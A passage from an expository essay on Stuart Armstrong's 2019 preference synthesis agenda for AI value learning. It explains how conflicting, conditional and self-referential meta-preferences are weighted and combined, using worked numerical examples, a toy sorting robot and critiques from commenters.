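# Conflicting and self-referential meta-preferences in Stuart Armstrong's preference synthesis agenda

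## What Armstrong's procedure takes in and what it produces

Value learning is the branch of AI safety research that studies how an AI system could work out what people want. Researchers mostly try to infer this from what people do or what they say they like. Both approaches are difficult because one person's preferences contradict each other, shift with mood and the phrasing of a question, and don't cover situations the person has never considered. In June 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, posted version 0.9 of a research agenda aimed at this problem. It sets out a procedure that takes the many small and conflicting preferences in the head of one person, H, at roughly one moment, and combines them into a single ranking of possible worlds. This ranking is the synthesised utility function, U_H, which gives every possible world a number,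 higher for better.

The scope is deliberately narrow and excludes how to merge the U_H of different people. U_H is also not a moral ideal, so if H is selfish or bigoted, U_H will be too. The procedure does remove factual mistakes. If H wants to date somebody because H believes this will bring happiness and respect, then happiness and respect go into U_H, and an AI acting on U_H would steer H away from the relationship if the belief were false. Armstrong put the chance that this approach would lead to a safe AI at 10% or a little more, and the chance that some of its ideas would help other methods at 95%.

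Later in 2019, Armstrong applied the procedure to an imaginary sorting robot in *Full toy model for preference learning*. By his 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he had moved to the company Aligned AI and to the related problem of how to extend a concept such as happiness to situations where its familiar features no longer occur together. He still listed as an open choice whether to extend ordinary preferences first or people's preferences about their preferences. A more recent critique, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), disputes that utility functions are a good model of human values.

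### From behaviour to mental models

The agenda rests on a negative result from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). Even an observer who knew everything a person would do in every situation could not deduce from that alone what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann split the person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions, biases included. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any R, some planner produces that behaviour from that R, so observation alone cannot rule out any R. Favouring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the simplest explanations include a person who wants nothing and just acts this way, and a person who wants exactly each action they take. Every sensible pair (p, R) also has an opposite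 that is about as simple, in which the person wants the reverse and plans so perversely that they take the same actions. To get further, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and these cannot come from the observations.

In 2019, Armstrong's normative assumption was that preferences sit in people's mental models. He acknowledges that this is a choice and that nothing in the universe forces it. Somebody thinking about a trip to the cinema has a small mental model containing the film, themselves, and a friend who is either there or not. Their judgement that one version is better is a partial preference, which compares situations that differ in one respect and leaves out the rest of the universe. "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)" is another. Each partial preference has a weight,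 which is its strength relative to the person's other preferences. The impossibility result no longer applies because it concerns behaviour, whereas mental models are inside the brain.

The drawback is that someone has to interpret the models. Armstrong wants to do this by testing what they predict. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he explained that a pattern of brain activity a researcher labels "hunger" should predict eating, and that if it predicts sex instead, the label is wrong. He considered this half of the project more important than combining the preferences, although people mostly had opinions about the combining.

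Data is also scarce, because H has only one mental model, or perhaps a few, in mind at any given moment. Asking H questions would provide more, but questions can create preferences that were not there before, and a long conversation can push them to extremes. A questioner that stands to gain from the answers also has a reason to rig them. Armstrong therefore defines H's preferences through one-step hypotheticals, short questions that take H only a small way from present experience. A question can include "Imagine that you and your family are in space", but not a lengthy description that could sway H. U_H depends on the answers H would give to millions of these questions. Most will never be asked, so the AI has to estimate the answers. Armstrong gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or what to do if plants were conscious, because people are bad at imagining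 them.

People can also mispredict what they will want in ordinary situations. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* describes someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly expects to want apples again. A one-step hypothetical would pick up this mistaken belief. The post presents this as a strong practical argument for sampling preferences over a period, which makes the procedure less dependent on a single moment.

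### The standard synthesis

Given partial preferences and their weights, the default method, called standard synthesis, first groups similar partial preferences and generalises each group until it applies to every possible world. A fear of being mugged in one alley might become a dislike of violence and theft anywhere. The generalised preference still compares worlds only on violence and theft.

The agenda leaves this step to ordinary machine learning, which one early reader doubted would work. If H values positive conscious experience, for example, then to generalise that value the AI must decide whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having a good time, which is a hard philosophical problem. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not solve it, but said the difficulty belonged earlier, in working out what H's mental symbols refer to. The problem is no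 easier to solve at that stage.

The procedure next normalises the preferences, because utility functions have no natural unit and need a common scale before they can be added. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he had found no normalisation method with all the formal properties one would like, and that he was using mean-max normalisation, which sets the best outcome at 1 and the average outcome at 0. The procedure then multiplies each normalised preference by its weight and adds the results.

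Suppose H has three ways to spend an evening, a preference for company and a preference for sleep. Under the preference for company, the raw scores are 10 for a late film with a friend, 8 for an early supper with the friend and 0 for a night in alone. Under the preference for sleep, they are 0, 8 and 10. Both sets of scores average 6, so normalising means subtracting 6 and dividing by 4. Let company have weight 2 and sleep weight 1.

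| Evening | Company | Sleep | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late film with a friend | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Early supper with a friend | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Night in alone | −1.5 | 1 | −2 |

Supper wins, although neither preference puts it first. This is what Armstrong means when he says that compromises will emerge from the sum. Contradictions worry him less than one might expect because few preferences are exact opposites. The winner is not very sensitive to the weights, since the film overtakes supper only when company weighs more than four times as much as sleep. *Relative exchange rate between preferences* recommends setting the weights by copying the trade-offs the person actually makes, rather than deciding those trade-offs in advance.

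Armstrong suggests a different default for combining preferences about H's own identity. Wanting to understand black holes oneself is an identity preference, whereas wanting somebody to understand them is a preference about the world. He thinks identity preferences are more fragile, so he suggests combining them with a smoothed minimum, which stays low as long as any one of them is poorly satisfied.

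The evening example hides a flaw in plain addition because both preferences rank all three outcomes, whereas real partial preferences usually compare only two. Armstrong showed the problem in *Toy model piece 5*. Suppose H has five partial preferences of weight 1 over five outcomes: A over B, A over C, B over C, B over D and B over E. Each comparison adds half a point to the winner's score and subtracts half a point from the loser's. A wins twice and scores 1. B wins three times and loses once, so it also scores 1, even though H prefers A in the only direct comparison between them. If H also preferred B to some irrelevant sixth outcome F, B would score higher than A.

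His replacement compares each partial preference's weight with the difference in utility between its two outcomes, and picks the utilities that minimize the total squared error. With B set at 0, A gets 2/3, C gets −2/3, and D and E each get −1. This order is correct, and being preferred to extra irrelevant outcomes no longer raises B above A.

The new rule also has a problem. If no chain of comparisons connects two groups of outcomes, the rule gives both groups the same average utility. For example, the sorting robot in *Full toy model for preference learning* dislikes seeing objects drift along a conveyor belt towards the exit, but for one type of object it has no preference between the belt and anywhere else. Some places on the belt therefore get a positive utility, although Armstrong remarks that by common sense none of them should.

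### Why a utility function, and why only an adequate one

Armstrong grants that human preferences are very far from being a utility function, but he wants to construct one, mainly because it is stable. People and AIs that can modify themselves will tend to get rid of preferences that make them lose something for no gain, as circular preferences do. In his example, someone swaps chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie, then notices that the next swap leads back to the mousse, and stops. Where they stop depends on the order of the offers. If preferences are going to settle anyway, he would rather build the settled version carefully than leave it to such accidents. A utility function is also easier to transfer from one agent or situation to another.

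He believes this gives up nothing in principle. Even strict rule-following can be expressed as a utility function that assigns 1 to a world where H keeps every rule and 0 to any other, though such a function behaves more like a constraint than like something to maximise. He concedes that the construction may lose things in practice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* identifies one such loss: some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists for comparing them, and a utility function cannot represent that. If H has no exchange rate between honesty and loyalty to a friend, the standard synthesis will still produce one.

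Armstrong seems to think the invented number is tolerable. On AXRP in 2022, he said that the value of the Mona Lisa in human lives is undefined for anyone who has not settled the question, and that most of the answers people might give lead neither to a world without art nor to one without living humans. The 2019 agenda tolerates similar arbitrariness in U_H as a whole. It aims for a U_H that avoids disasters and stays close to what H actually cares about, and it accepts that many different versions would be adequate. If H is torn evenly between maximising total happiness and maximising average happiness, a 50/50 mix and a 45/55 mix could lead a powerful AI to create very different futures, and a strict maximiser of either mix would think the other's future very bad. But H never held the view to that precision, and should find both futures about equally good.

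But Armstrong regards elegance as a danger. Philosophers often recommend reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises their preferences until preferences and meta-preferences agree. Very simple preferences and complete indifference both reach that state easily, so a search for agreement can discard most of what the person valued. As a warning, Armstrong imagines a version of himself who wants to become more compassionate, and who still wants this after each improvement. He ends up valuing rocks as much as people and removes the people for the sake of the mountains.

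Another objection to Armstrong's procedure is that it relies on so many hand-made choices. In *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, Charlie Steiner likened his own view to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods relying on raw computation have tended to beat methods with human insight built in. When his Future of Life Institute interviewer raised the same point, Armstrong replied that Sutton's cases have a clear measure of success, such as whether a chess program wins. Nobody has the correct U_H to compare results with, so no amount of data can show that the procedure has oversimplified. This is a good defence of his caution about simplicity, but it gives less support to the particular categories he sorts preferences into. He wanted to test that part of the method with experiments in toy environments.

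### Four kinds of meta-preference

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences one should have or how much they should count. The agenda treats meta-preferences differently according to what they are about.

Many meta-preferences concern ordinary preferences, such as "I want to be more generous" or "I want to have consistent preferences". These raise or lower the weights of the preferences they refer to, provided the meta-preferences can be ordered so that each refers only to preferences below it.

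Synthesis meta-preferences concern how preferences are combined. A philosopher might want higher-order meta-preferences to count for more. Someone who wants to be thin but also wants the cake in front of them may want long-term preferences to get priority, which the standard synthesis does not give them by default. *Toy model #6* also includes the use of reason in this category, as one of several ways to resolve a conflict between preferences. Armstrong requires synthesis meta-preferences to address how the procedure runs and does not let them dictate the form of the result. For example, H may ask for simple preferences to get extra weight, but may not require that U_H itself be simple.

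Global meta-preferences are judgements about the result as a whole, such as the fear of a siren world (a future that looks wonderful on inspection but is actually terrible) or the wish to keep growing morally after the AI has computed one's values. Armstrong thinks that forcing these concerns into the same format as the other preferences would defeat their purpose, so he uses them only to design the procedure and check its output. This raises the question of whose judgement applies, since most people have never thought about preference synthesis. The designers will probably override H in places, and Armstrong asks only that they notice when they do.

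Self-referential meta-preferences apply to themselves, directly or through a cycle of others. "All simple meta-preferences should be penalised" is itself simple, so it would penalise itself. "I want a simple moral system" is also simple, so it could keep increasing its own weight. Armstrong starts from a fixed default method to stop such loops from running away, but he does not claim that this deals with every case. He excludes some self-referencing contradictory preferences when he sums up what goes into U_H, and section 4.5 of the agenda lists them as a remaining problem, along with the human habit of rejecting values that someone else has worked out.

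## Settling conflicts by ranking meta-preferences in levels

If H's meta-preferences are ordered into levels, Armstrong's procedure settles conflicts between them one level at a time, starting from the top. It combines the highest meta-preferences by standard synthesis and uses the result to raise or lower the weights one level below. It then combines that level using the new weights, and repeats this until it reaches the ordinary preferences.

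### Simplicity against fragility

Armstrong wants the procedure to resolve contradictions such as the one between "I want a simple moral system" and "value is fragile and needs to be preserved". Suppose H gives the first weight 5 and the second weight 3. Both bear on H's idiosyncratic preferences, such as the feelings that nobody should throw away a book (weight 1) and that promises to the dead still bind (weight 6). The wish for simplicity subtracts 5 from each of these weights and the wish to preserve value adds 3, so each falls by 2. The feeling about promises drops to 4, and the feeling about books disappears. Its weight stops at 0 because a negative weight would mean that H wants people to throw books away.

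If the two meta-preferences had equal weight, nothing would change. A tie therefore favors somebody who wants to preserve value, since they would choose to leave everything in place.

If we add a preference one level higher, "I shouldn't let my love of tidiness run my life", with weight 2, it lowers the wish for simplicity from 5 to 3. The two meta-preferences then cancel out, and the feeling about books remains. If the procedure had started at the lowest level, it would already have removed that feeling.

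Subtracting weights removes the need to assume that higher-level preferences always override lower-level ones. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to live up to some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. *Learning (meta-)preferences* does make that assumption, because it was unclear how to weigh the levels against each other. There, a third-order preference for imagination, however weak, can overrule part of a second-order preference for avoiding procrastination.

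Armstrong would let meta-preferences delete ordinary preferences about the world, but he is less sure about letting them delete preferences about H's identity. He suggests moving the point from which the procedure measures satisfaction of identity preferences, so that they matter less but don't vanish.

Meta-preferences can also influence how the procedure groups preferences. Someone who wants to be free of bias has some idea of what a bias is, and if this wish is strong, it makes sense to group preferences by whether they are biases. *Moral as a preference label* treats morality similarly, since people call some preferences "moral" and have a meta-preference that these should get extra weight. It is hard to decide which preferences count as moral, because many people have moral-sounding preferences about films and other entertainment.

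### Preferences about the method

Synthesis meta-preferences seem to raise a circularity problem. If H objects to adding up weighted preferences, why should the procedure decide how much that objection counts by adding up weights?

Armstrong uses the default method anyway, because if H's meta-preferences could choose the whole method, the procedure might never reach an answer, or some preferences might boost themselves through feedback. He would let meta-preferences determine much more of their own synthesis if someone found a way to avoid both problems. He compares the default to giving an AI a rough design for a Formula One car, with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor. The AI may change much of the design, but it has a sensible place to start. Where synthesis meta-preferences have several levels, the default combines only the highest level, and the result determines how to combine the next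 level down.

H may ask for simple preferences to get extra weight, because this only changes weights that the procedure already has. Requiring U_H itself to be simple would set a condition on a result that doesn't exist yet, and the procedure might have to keep discarding preferences, however strongly H held them, until the result was simple enough.

When a synthesis meta-preference is permitted, the procedure mixes the utility function it produces with the one the default produces, and the default has its own weight. Suppose that, for the person who wants to be thin but also wants the cake in front of them, the default scores eating the cake at 8 and leaving it at 4, while a method that puts long-term preferences first scores them at 2 and 10. If the default has weight 3 and the wish to put long-term preferences first has weight 1, eating the cake scores higher, with (3 × 8 + 1 × 2) / 4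 = 6.5 against (3 × 4 + 1 × 10) / 4 = 5.5 for leaving it. If the default's weight were 1, eating the cake would score 5 and leaving it would score 7. Nothing in H's mind determines the default's weight, so the designers have to choose it, and Armstrong admits that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

H could also settle some contradictions directly. *Toy model #6* describes explaining a contradiction to H and asking H to resolve it, but notes that the answer can depend on how the question is phrased.

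### The sorting robot

Armstrong tested the ordered case on the robot in *Full toy model for preference learning*, which sorts "rubes" (red cubes) and "bleggs" (blue eggs) into bins. He gave the robot one meta-preference, with weight 1, that its preferences about rubes and bleggs should mirror each other, and another, with weight 2, that only preferences involving the bins should matter.

| The robot's preference | Weight before | Weight after |
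|---|---|---|
| Rube in the rube bin rather than the blegg bin | 20 | 19 |
| Rube in the rube bin rather than on the floor | 12 | 11 |
| Rube on the floor rather than in the blegg bin | 12 | 11 |
| Blegg in the blegg bin rather than the rube bin | 17 | 18 |
| Blegg in the blegg bin rather than on the floor | 9 | 10 |
| Blegg on the floor rather than in the rube bin | 9 | 10 |
| Rube on the floor rather than on the conveyor belt | 2 | 0 |
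| Objects not moving along the belt towards the exit | 1 | 0 |

The meta-preference for symmetry moves the weights for rubes and bleggs each 1 closer to their midpoint. This shrinks the gap between them from 3 to 1, and a meta-preference with a weight of 1.5 would have closed it. The other meta-preference removes both preferences about the belt, which also removes the strange positive scores that the squared-error rule gave to some places on it.

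A meta-preference of weight 2 can delete the belt preferences because it acts on their weights, which were only 2 and 1, and not on the 4.44 points they could take from the robot for each rube that left the room. It subtracts its full 2 from every preference it covers, so it would have deleted twenty such preferences too. The outcome therefore depends on how finely the procedure divides H's preferences. One preference of weight 6 would survive with weight 4, but the same concern divided into six preferences of weight 1 would disappear.

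Deleting the belt preferences has the side effect of removing a reason for the robot to stop strange objects. Later in the example, such objects start to arrive on the belt, some of them alive, and the robot can press a button to stop them. A cautious robot that still cared about the belt might press it, since any of these objects might count as a rube and lose the robot points by leaving the belt. A robot that cares only about the bins can ignore them.

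Armstrong also gave the robot a synthesis meta-preference that reduces each weight by the standard deviation of the robot's answers, which vary with the phrasing of the question. The resulting utility function gives 9 points for correctly sorting a rube and 8.4 for a blegg. The procedure mixes this function with the default version, as in the cake example.

Meta-preferences can also correct the robot's mistakes about its own preferences. When a second robot joins it, the first expects to value both robots' sorting equally. Once work begins, it cares much more about its own sorting whenever it is behind. If it has a strong meta-preference for following its future judgements, the procedure uses this competitive preference instead of the equal weighting it predicted.

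### Conditional meta-preferences

Armstrong thinks meta-preferences are generally conditional. For example, people want to adopt a philosophical position if they hear a very convincing argument for it, or to give up a cause if it leads to disaster. Some conditions have little to do with the truth. A person may want to keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, but drop it if most of their friends do.

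This creates a loophole. One-step hypotheticals exclude long descriptions that could sway H, but if H wants to believe any long theory that sounds convincing, the procedure would have to consider what those theories would persuade H of. The procedure can't just ban conditional meta-preferences, because the same preference can often be stated with or without a condition. "I love chocolate" amounts to much the same as "I love delicious things" plus the fact that H finds chocolate delicious.

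Armstrong therefore accepts a condition only if it could be satisfied by a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate H. He also gives more weight to conditional meta-preferences that fit a consistent story about who H is or wants to be. He adds that the wish to believe convincing theories might cancel itself out, since many theories can sound convincing. That seems right only if nobody selects which theories H hears.

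Conditional meta-preferences can be useful too. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* suggests that, in theory, the right meta-preference would let the procedure account for tastes that change from day to day, even though it examines H at only a single moment.

Armstrong's worked example on population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds with different numbers of people, shows how much an argument can affect the result. In the example, H has thought little about the subject but is vaguely drawn to total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. H also values equality, knows many examples of good and bad societies from history and fiction, and has a meta-preference for simple theories.

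The AI predicts how H would react to the mere addition argument. The argument starts from the idea that adding people with lives worth living makes a world no worse. It leads by small steps to the "repugnant conclusion" that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller, flourishing one. H accepts the steps but is repelled by the conclusion. Armstrong uses the argument to transfer part of the weight of H's wish for simplicity to total utilitarianism. He then takes a weighted sum of total utilitarianism, equality and a theory fitted to H's examples, which mainly gives priority to the worst off. The weights are similar, so the sum favours worlds that do reasonably well by all three standards.

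The extra weight for total utilitarianism depends on when the AI considers the argument. Armstrong tested the argument against total utilitarianism and equality separately. If he had tested it against H's combined view, it would have failed and transferred no weight. He chose his approach because the argument sounds persuasive even to people whose overall preferences should lead them to reject it. One could equally take this as a reason to transfer no weight.

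In this example Armstrong is reluctant to delete any preference, because he thinks most AI catastrophes involve utility functions that are too simple, and a very weak preference does little harm. A commenter disagreed and imagined a thousand weak preferences, one of them wrongly defined so that it gives paperclips an enormous score. If the preferences are added together, that score outweighs all the others. Armstrong agreed that keeping every preference is not enough for safety and said a soft minimum would be better than a sum.

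### Checking the result

U_H has some built-in protection against disaster. If bad extrapolation turned H's preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth into a reason to kill everyone, H's strong preference against killing everyone would count against that conclusion. Armstrong still wants global meta-preferences as a further check. He recommends a small set of criteria, which the designers could apply or have an AI apply during the synthesis. He also considers a "Last Judge" who could reject the finished result, which is a sensible precaution when mistakes would do more harm than perfection would do good.

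One such judgement concerns the argument that people's inconsistent preferences do them little harm. If the argument is correct, copying their preferences in detail is less risky. A synthesis meta-preference could be "copy more detail if this argument is correct", but the procedure would then have to work out whether it is, so Armstrong leaves the question to the final check. If H does have global preferences, the designers can let these change the design automatically.

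### Are people reliable about their meta-preferences?

In *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, Charlie Steiner doubted that the meta-preferences the procedure relies on would improve the result, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. He accepted that Armstrong's scheme needs meta-preferences, but attributed this need to its design. The scheme repeatedly questions models of H that don't remember their previous answers, so it needs H's own principles to make the answers consistent. Steiner thought an explicit model of the person could provide this consistency instead.

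It is also unclear what counts as a meta-preference. Steiner points out in *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* that a smoker's wish to quit might mean that they would take a pill to stop, that they feel and talk in certain ways, or that they would change an AI's code so that it didn't treat smoking as one of their real preferences. A smoker might do one of these and not the others, so the procedure would need to specify which of them determines the weight.

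Armstrong had similar doubts after trying the method on himself in *Preference synthesis illustrated* (2020). He ranked the Star Wars films and found three possible meta-preferences: avoiding circular rankings, using criteria he could defend in public, and showing that *Revenge of the Sith* wasn't a bad film. The second was partly subconscious, and the third looked more like an ordinary preference. He concluded that if the category of meta-preferences wasn't clear, that part of the agenda needed work. In the comments, Gordon Seidoh Worley questioned whether people have meta-preferences that behave systematically at all.

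The weights offer some protection against bad principles, since a casual remark about how to reason should have a low weight and so can't remove a strong preference. But people can also be confident about bad principles, and the robot example shows that even a weak meta-preference can delete many weak preferences at once.

### Could the procedure lock in bad values?

Wei Dai, who writes about the nature and methods of philosophy, raised a different concern in the comments on an earlier version of the method. He worried that many people seem to have terrible meta-preferences, and that an AI using them could lock in bad values before anyone understood how to do philosophy properly. He would worry less if the AI used the meta-preferences of somebody like the philosopher William MacAskill. He argued that if some moral truth applies to everyone, avoiding a terrible outcome requires a kind of paternalism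 about how people reason, which Armstrong's method lacks.

Armstrong replied that for people with terrible meta-preferences, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. This may help, but somebody has to decide whose meta-preferences are terrible, and H can't be relied on to judge that. So the reply brings in some of the paternalism that Dai wanted, and it fits badly with the rule that U_H should be selfish or bigoted if H is.

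Another exchange was about whether H could protect against this in advance. A commenter said two things would convince them that objective moral truths exist: centuries of safe debate among philosophers ending in agreement, or a convincing argument from an AI that people had good reason to trust on philosophy. Armstrong said the procedure could easily include these as conditional meta-preferences, but that a moral truth found this way would influence U_H heavily without dominating it, because the commenter's present concern for moral truth doesn't dominate their other preferences. Anyone who wanted it to dominate would have to make it a global meta-preference. Armstrong was puzzled by the idea that a moral truth could exist and still fail to convince everyone. For someone who thinks it could, giving that truth only partial influence may mean wasting most of the future.

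### Normalisation depends on ability and timing

In the population-ethics example, Armstrong normalised each utility function by comparing the best H could do for it with the worst H could do against it. A commenter objected that this normalisation depends on what H is able to do. The commenter estimated that somebody who could take over the universe could create 8 billion times as much happiness as somebody who controls only one person's share of it. For values with sharply diminishing returns, the same increase in power might make a difference of only a factor of 2 or 100. The relative importance of H's values would therefore change with H's abilities, and two people who differed only in ability would get different utility functions.

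Armstrong first said that either a realistic or an unlimited estimate of H's abilities would work, then corrected himself and chose the realistic one. He accepted that ability matters because he wanted to measure how much is at stake in H's choice to help or oppose a value, which is a great deal if H is about to program a powerful AI. This explains why the measure depends on ability, but doesn't show why greater ability should change what a person wants.

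The timing of normalisation also matters. Suppose one utility function will reach 0 or 1 within a day and then change by at most one ten-billionth, while another reaches 1 only if H repeats the same action every day for ten years. If they are normalised today, the two count about equally. Normalising in two days' time would stretch the first function's tiny remaining range until it counted as much as the ten-year project. Armstrong would therefore normalise only once. The commenter replied that people would almost certainly regret this and preferred to keep the options open. Armstrong said the problem affects any normalisation based on expected future differences, and that his method was better than the alternatives he knew.

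As an alternative, Armstrong considered turning each utility function into concrete examples and measuring how strongly H approves of them, but people often react much the same to a large number of lives as to a far larger one. Copying H's actual trade-offs, as *Relative exchange rate between preferences* recommends, would also avoid choosing a formula. But it requires imagining H in situations quite distant from the present, and Armstrong gives less weight to people's answers about less familiar situations.

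## When meta-preferences refer to themselves or to each other

Meta-preferences can be ranked in levels only if each one can sit above everything it refers to. "All simple meta-preferences should be penalised" is itself a simple meta-preference, so it would have to sit above itself. Loops of meta-preferences that refer to each other cause the same problem. Suppose H believes both "I should trust my feelings over clever arguments" and "I should trust arguments over my feelings". Each belief lowers the weight of the other, so the outcome depends on which one the procedure ranks higher, and H has no view about that.

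If the procedure kept reapplying self-referential preferences, some would reinforce themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is simple, so if it starts with weight 5 and fully supports itself, its weight rises to 10, then 15, and keeps growing without limit. Others would undermine themselves. If "all simple meta-preferences should be penalised" starts with weight 8 and fully opposes itself, its weight drops to 0. It then no longer penalises anything, so its weight returns to 8, and the procedure alternates between the two forever. A weight of 4 would be a fixed point, which reapplying the preference leaves unchanged (8 − 4 = 4), but the procedure never reaches it. "I want complexity in my values" has the same problem because it is also simple.

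In a longer loop, the effect of raising one weight depends on the number of disapproving links. If the number is odd, the loop pushes that weight back down, and if it is even, including zero, the loop pushes it further up. H's two beliefs about feelings and arguments therefore form a self-reinforcing loop, even though they oppose each other. Whichever belief gets ahead weakens the other and so gets further ahead.

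### Averaging over every ordering

Armstrong proposed a way to handle cycles a year before the agenda, in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018). It uses endorsement, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how far holding one preference means disapproving or approving of another. Disapproving of a preference is different from approving of its opposite. In the comments, Armstrong contrasted "I want to be thin", "I want to be fat" and "I don't want to care about my weight". The third reduces the weight given to the wish to be thin, to 0 at the lowest, without creating a wish to be fat.

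The method first sets every preference's endorsement of itself to zero. This removes the most direct kind of self-reference, and "all simple meta-preferences should be penalised" just keeps its weight of 8. The method then puts all the preferences in some order and goes through the list once. The first preference keeps its own weight. Each later one gets its own weight plus a contribution from every preference before it, which is the earlier preference's adjusted weight multiplied by its endorsement of the later one. If the total is negative, the weight becomes 0. For an ordering σ, the adjusted weight of a preference v is

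W_σ(v) = max(0, W(v) + Σ θ(u, v) × W_σ(u)),

where W(v) is v's own weight, θ(u, v) is u's endorsement of v, and the sum covers every u that comes before v. The method does this for every possible ordering and averages the results. Since each pass only looks back at weights it has already calculated, it can't get stuck in a loop.

Suppose trusting feelings has weight 10, trusting arguments has weight 6, and each fully disendorses the other. If feelings come first, they stay at 10 and arguments fall to 0. If arguments come first, they stay at 6 and feelings fall to 4. Averaging the two orders gives feelings a weight of 7 and arguments a weight of 3.

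The table compares this with repeated updating, which recalculates both weights at once from their starting values and the other's current weight.

| How the two preferences relate | Starting weights | Average over orderings | Repeated updating | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each disendorses the other | 10 and 6 | 7 and 3 | Settles at 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| Each disendorses the other | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 | Flips between 10 and 10, and 0 and 0 | Every split that adds up to 10 |
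| Each endorses the other | 10 and 6 | 13 and 11 | Grows without limit | None |
| The first endorses the second, which disendorses the first | 10 and 6 | 7 and 11 | Circles without settling | 2 and 8 |

The third row could describe someone whose conscience tells them to follow their church, and whose church tells them to follow their conscience. In the last row, H wants to take friends' advice, and they advise H to think independently.

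Averaging always gives an answer, but in this table the answer is a fixed point only when the two opposing preferences start with equal weights. With weights of 10 and 6, the only self-consistent result removes H's trust in arguments completely, whereas averaging halves its weight. This fits Armstrong's aims, because self-consistency wasn't one of his criteria for an adequate method. He called a method adequate if its result isn't disastrous by H's current values, and if any strong preference strongly influences the result unless H's other preferences strongly oppose it.

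### What averaging costs

Armstrong told readers who didn't care for the mathematics to skip it, because it contained no real insight. But the formula has consequences, some of them unwelcome.

One problem with averaging over orderings is that it weakens meta-preferences that aren't part of any cycle. In Armstrong's example, "all human enhancements are fine" fully disendorses "I want to avoid liposuction". If their weights are 4 and 10, ranking in levels lowers the weight of the liposuction preference to 6. Averaging lowers it only to 8, because the meta-preference comes too late to have any effect in half of the orderings. It would make more sense to use levels wherever they work and average only within cycles.

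The result also depends on how the procedure divides up H's preferences, as it did for the sorting robot. A single preference of weight 8 that opposes itself keeps all 8. If the procedure records it as two near-copies of weight 4 that oppose each other, each ends at 2, for a total of 4. If they support each other instead, each ends at 6, for a total of 12.

This effect can be much larger in bigger groups. If ten preferences of weight 1 all fully endorse one another, as the parts of a tight ideology might, their adjusted weights in any ordering are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. Their total weight rises from 10 to 1,023. If the endorsements are only 0.1, the total is about 16, so the problem is confined to groups of preferences that support each other strongly.

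Armstrong sets two conditions for letting meta-preferences determine more of their own synthesis. The process must always reach an answer, and it must not let preferences gain weight through feedback. Averaging therefore meets only the first condition. Rescaling each mutually supporting group to its original total weight would prevent the gain, but H's approval of the group as a whole would then have no effect.

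The number of orderings is a smaller problem. There are n! orderings of n preferences, which is about 3.6 million for ten preferences and 2.4 billion billion for twenty, but an AI could estimate the average from a random sample of them.

Armstrong also limited self-reference in the choice of method by using a fixed default, as in the agenda, to set how much H's preferences about the method count. He doubted that many people have strong intuitions about how to choose between methods for choosing methods, and suspected that anyone who did would mostly be trying to help a particular ordinary preference.

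### An infinite hierarchy and some formal tools

A commenter on the 2018 post suggested removing cycles by copying preferences onto separate levels. Preferences at level 0 concern outcomes, those at level 1 endorse or disendorse preferences at level 0, and each higher level refers only to the level directly below. "Trust arguments over feelings" would appear at many levels, each time applying to the copy of the conflicting preference one level down. For any fixed number of levels this gives one definite answer, and the commenter proposed taking the limit as the number of levels goes to infinity.

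As the commenter noticed, this is equivalent to repeated updating, so it gives the same results as in the table. Trust in feelings at weight 10 eliminates trust in arguments at weight 6, and two opposing meta-preferences of weight 10 each alternate between 10 and 0 depending on whether the number of levels is odd or even. The commenter thought this failure to converge could be a way of handling contradictions. It would at least show which of H's preferences contain one, whereas averaging gives 5 and 5 and hides the contradiction. But an AI that has to act still needs a definite weight for each preference, which the alternation doesn't provide.

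One could also keep asking H. In another discussion, a commenter wondered why an AI couldn't show people that their view depends on which philosopher they meet first, and then use their judgement after learning this. That might settle some cases, but the new judgement could depend on how the AI presented the choice.

Armstrong named two existing tools that he could have used. Paul Christiano's probabilistic self-reference lets a formal system assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, so a paradoxical statement can get an intermediate probability. By analogy, the preference that switched between 8 and 0 would settle at 4. Scott Aaronson's eigenmorality defines moral people as those who cooperate with other moral people, and solves this circular definition with the kind of algebra that search engines use to rank web pages. Unmodified, eigenmorality would give equal weight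 to two preferences that fully endorse each other, even if H initially cared far more about one of them.

In 2019 Armstrong thought that explicit self-contradictions in preferences could probably be resolved with some version of logical uncertainty, the study of how to assign probabilities to logical claims not yet proved or disproved. He told the Future of Life Institute that a utility function can become inconsistent if it refers to the person's own preferences, and that he hoped work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would clarify this. These tools could supply a consistent answer, but they wouldn't show that H would be happy with it.

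### All-or-nothing values

Some preferences cause trouble because they refer to the finished utility function, U_H. Armstrong had the impression that some total utilitarians strongly prefer a U_H that is 100% total utilitarian to one that is 99.99% total utilitarian and 0.01% something else. They are persuaded by arguments that only total utilitarianism avoids a series of counterintuitive conclusions, and adding a little of another theory brings those conclusions back. Armstrong didn't think the conclusions were real problems, but he wanted his method to handle the preferences of people who did.

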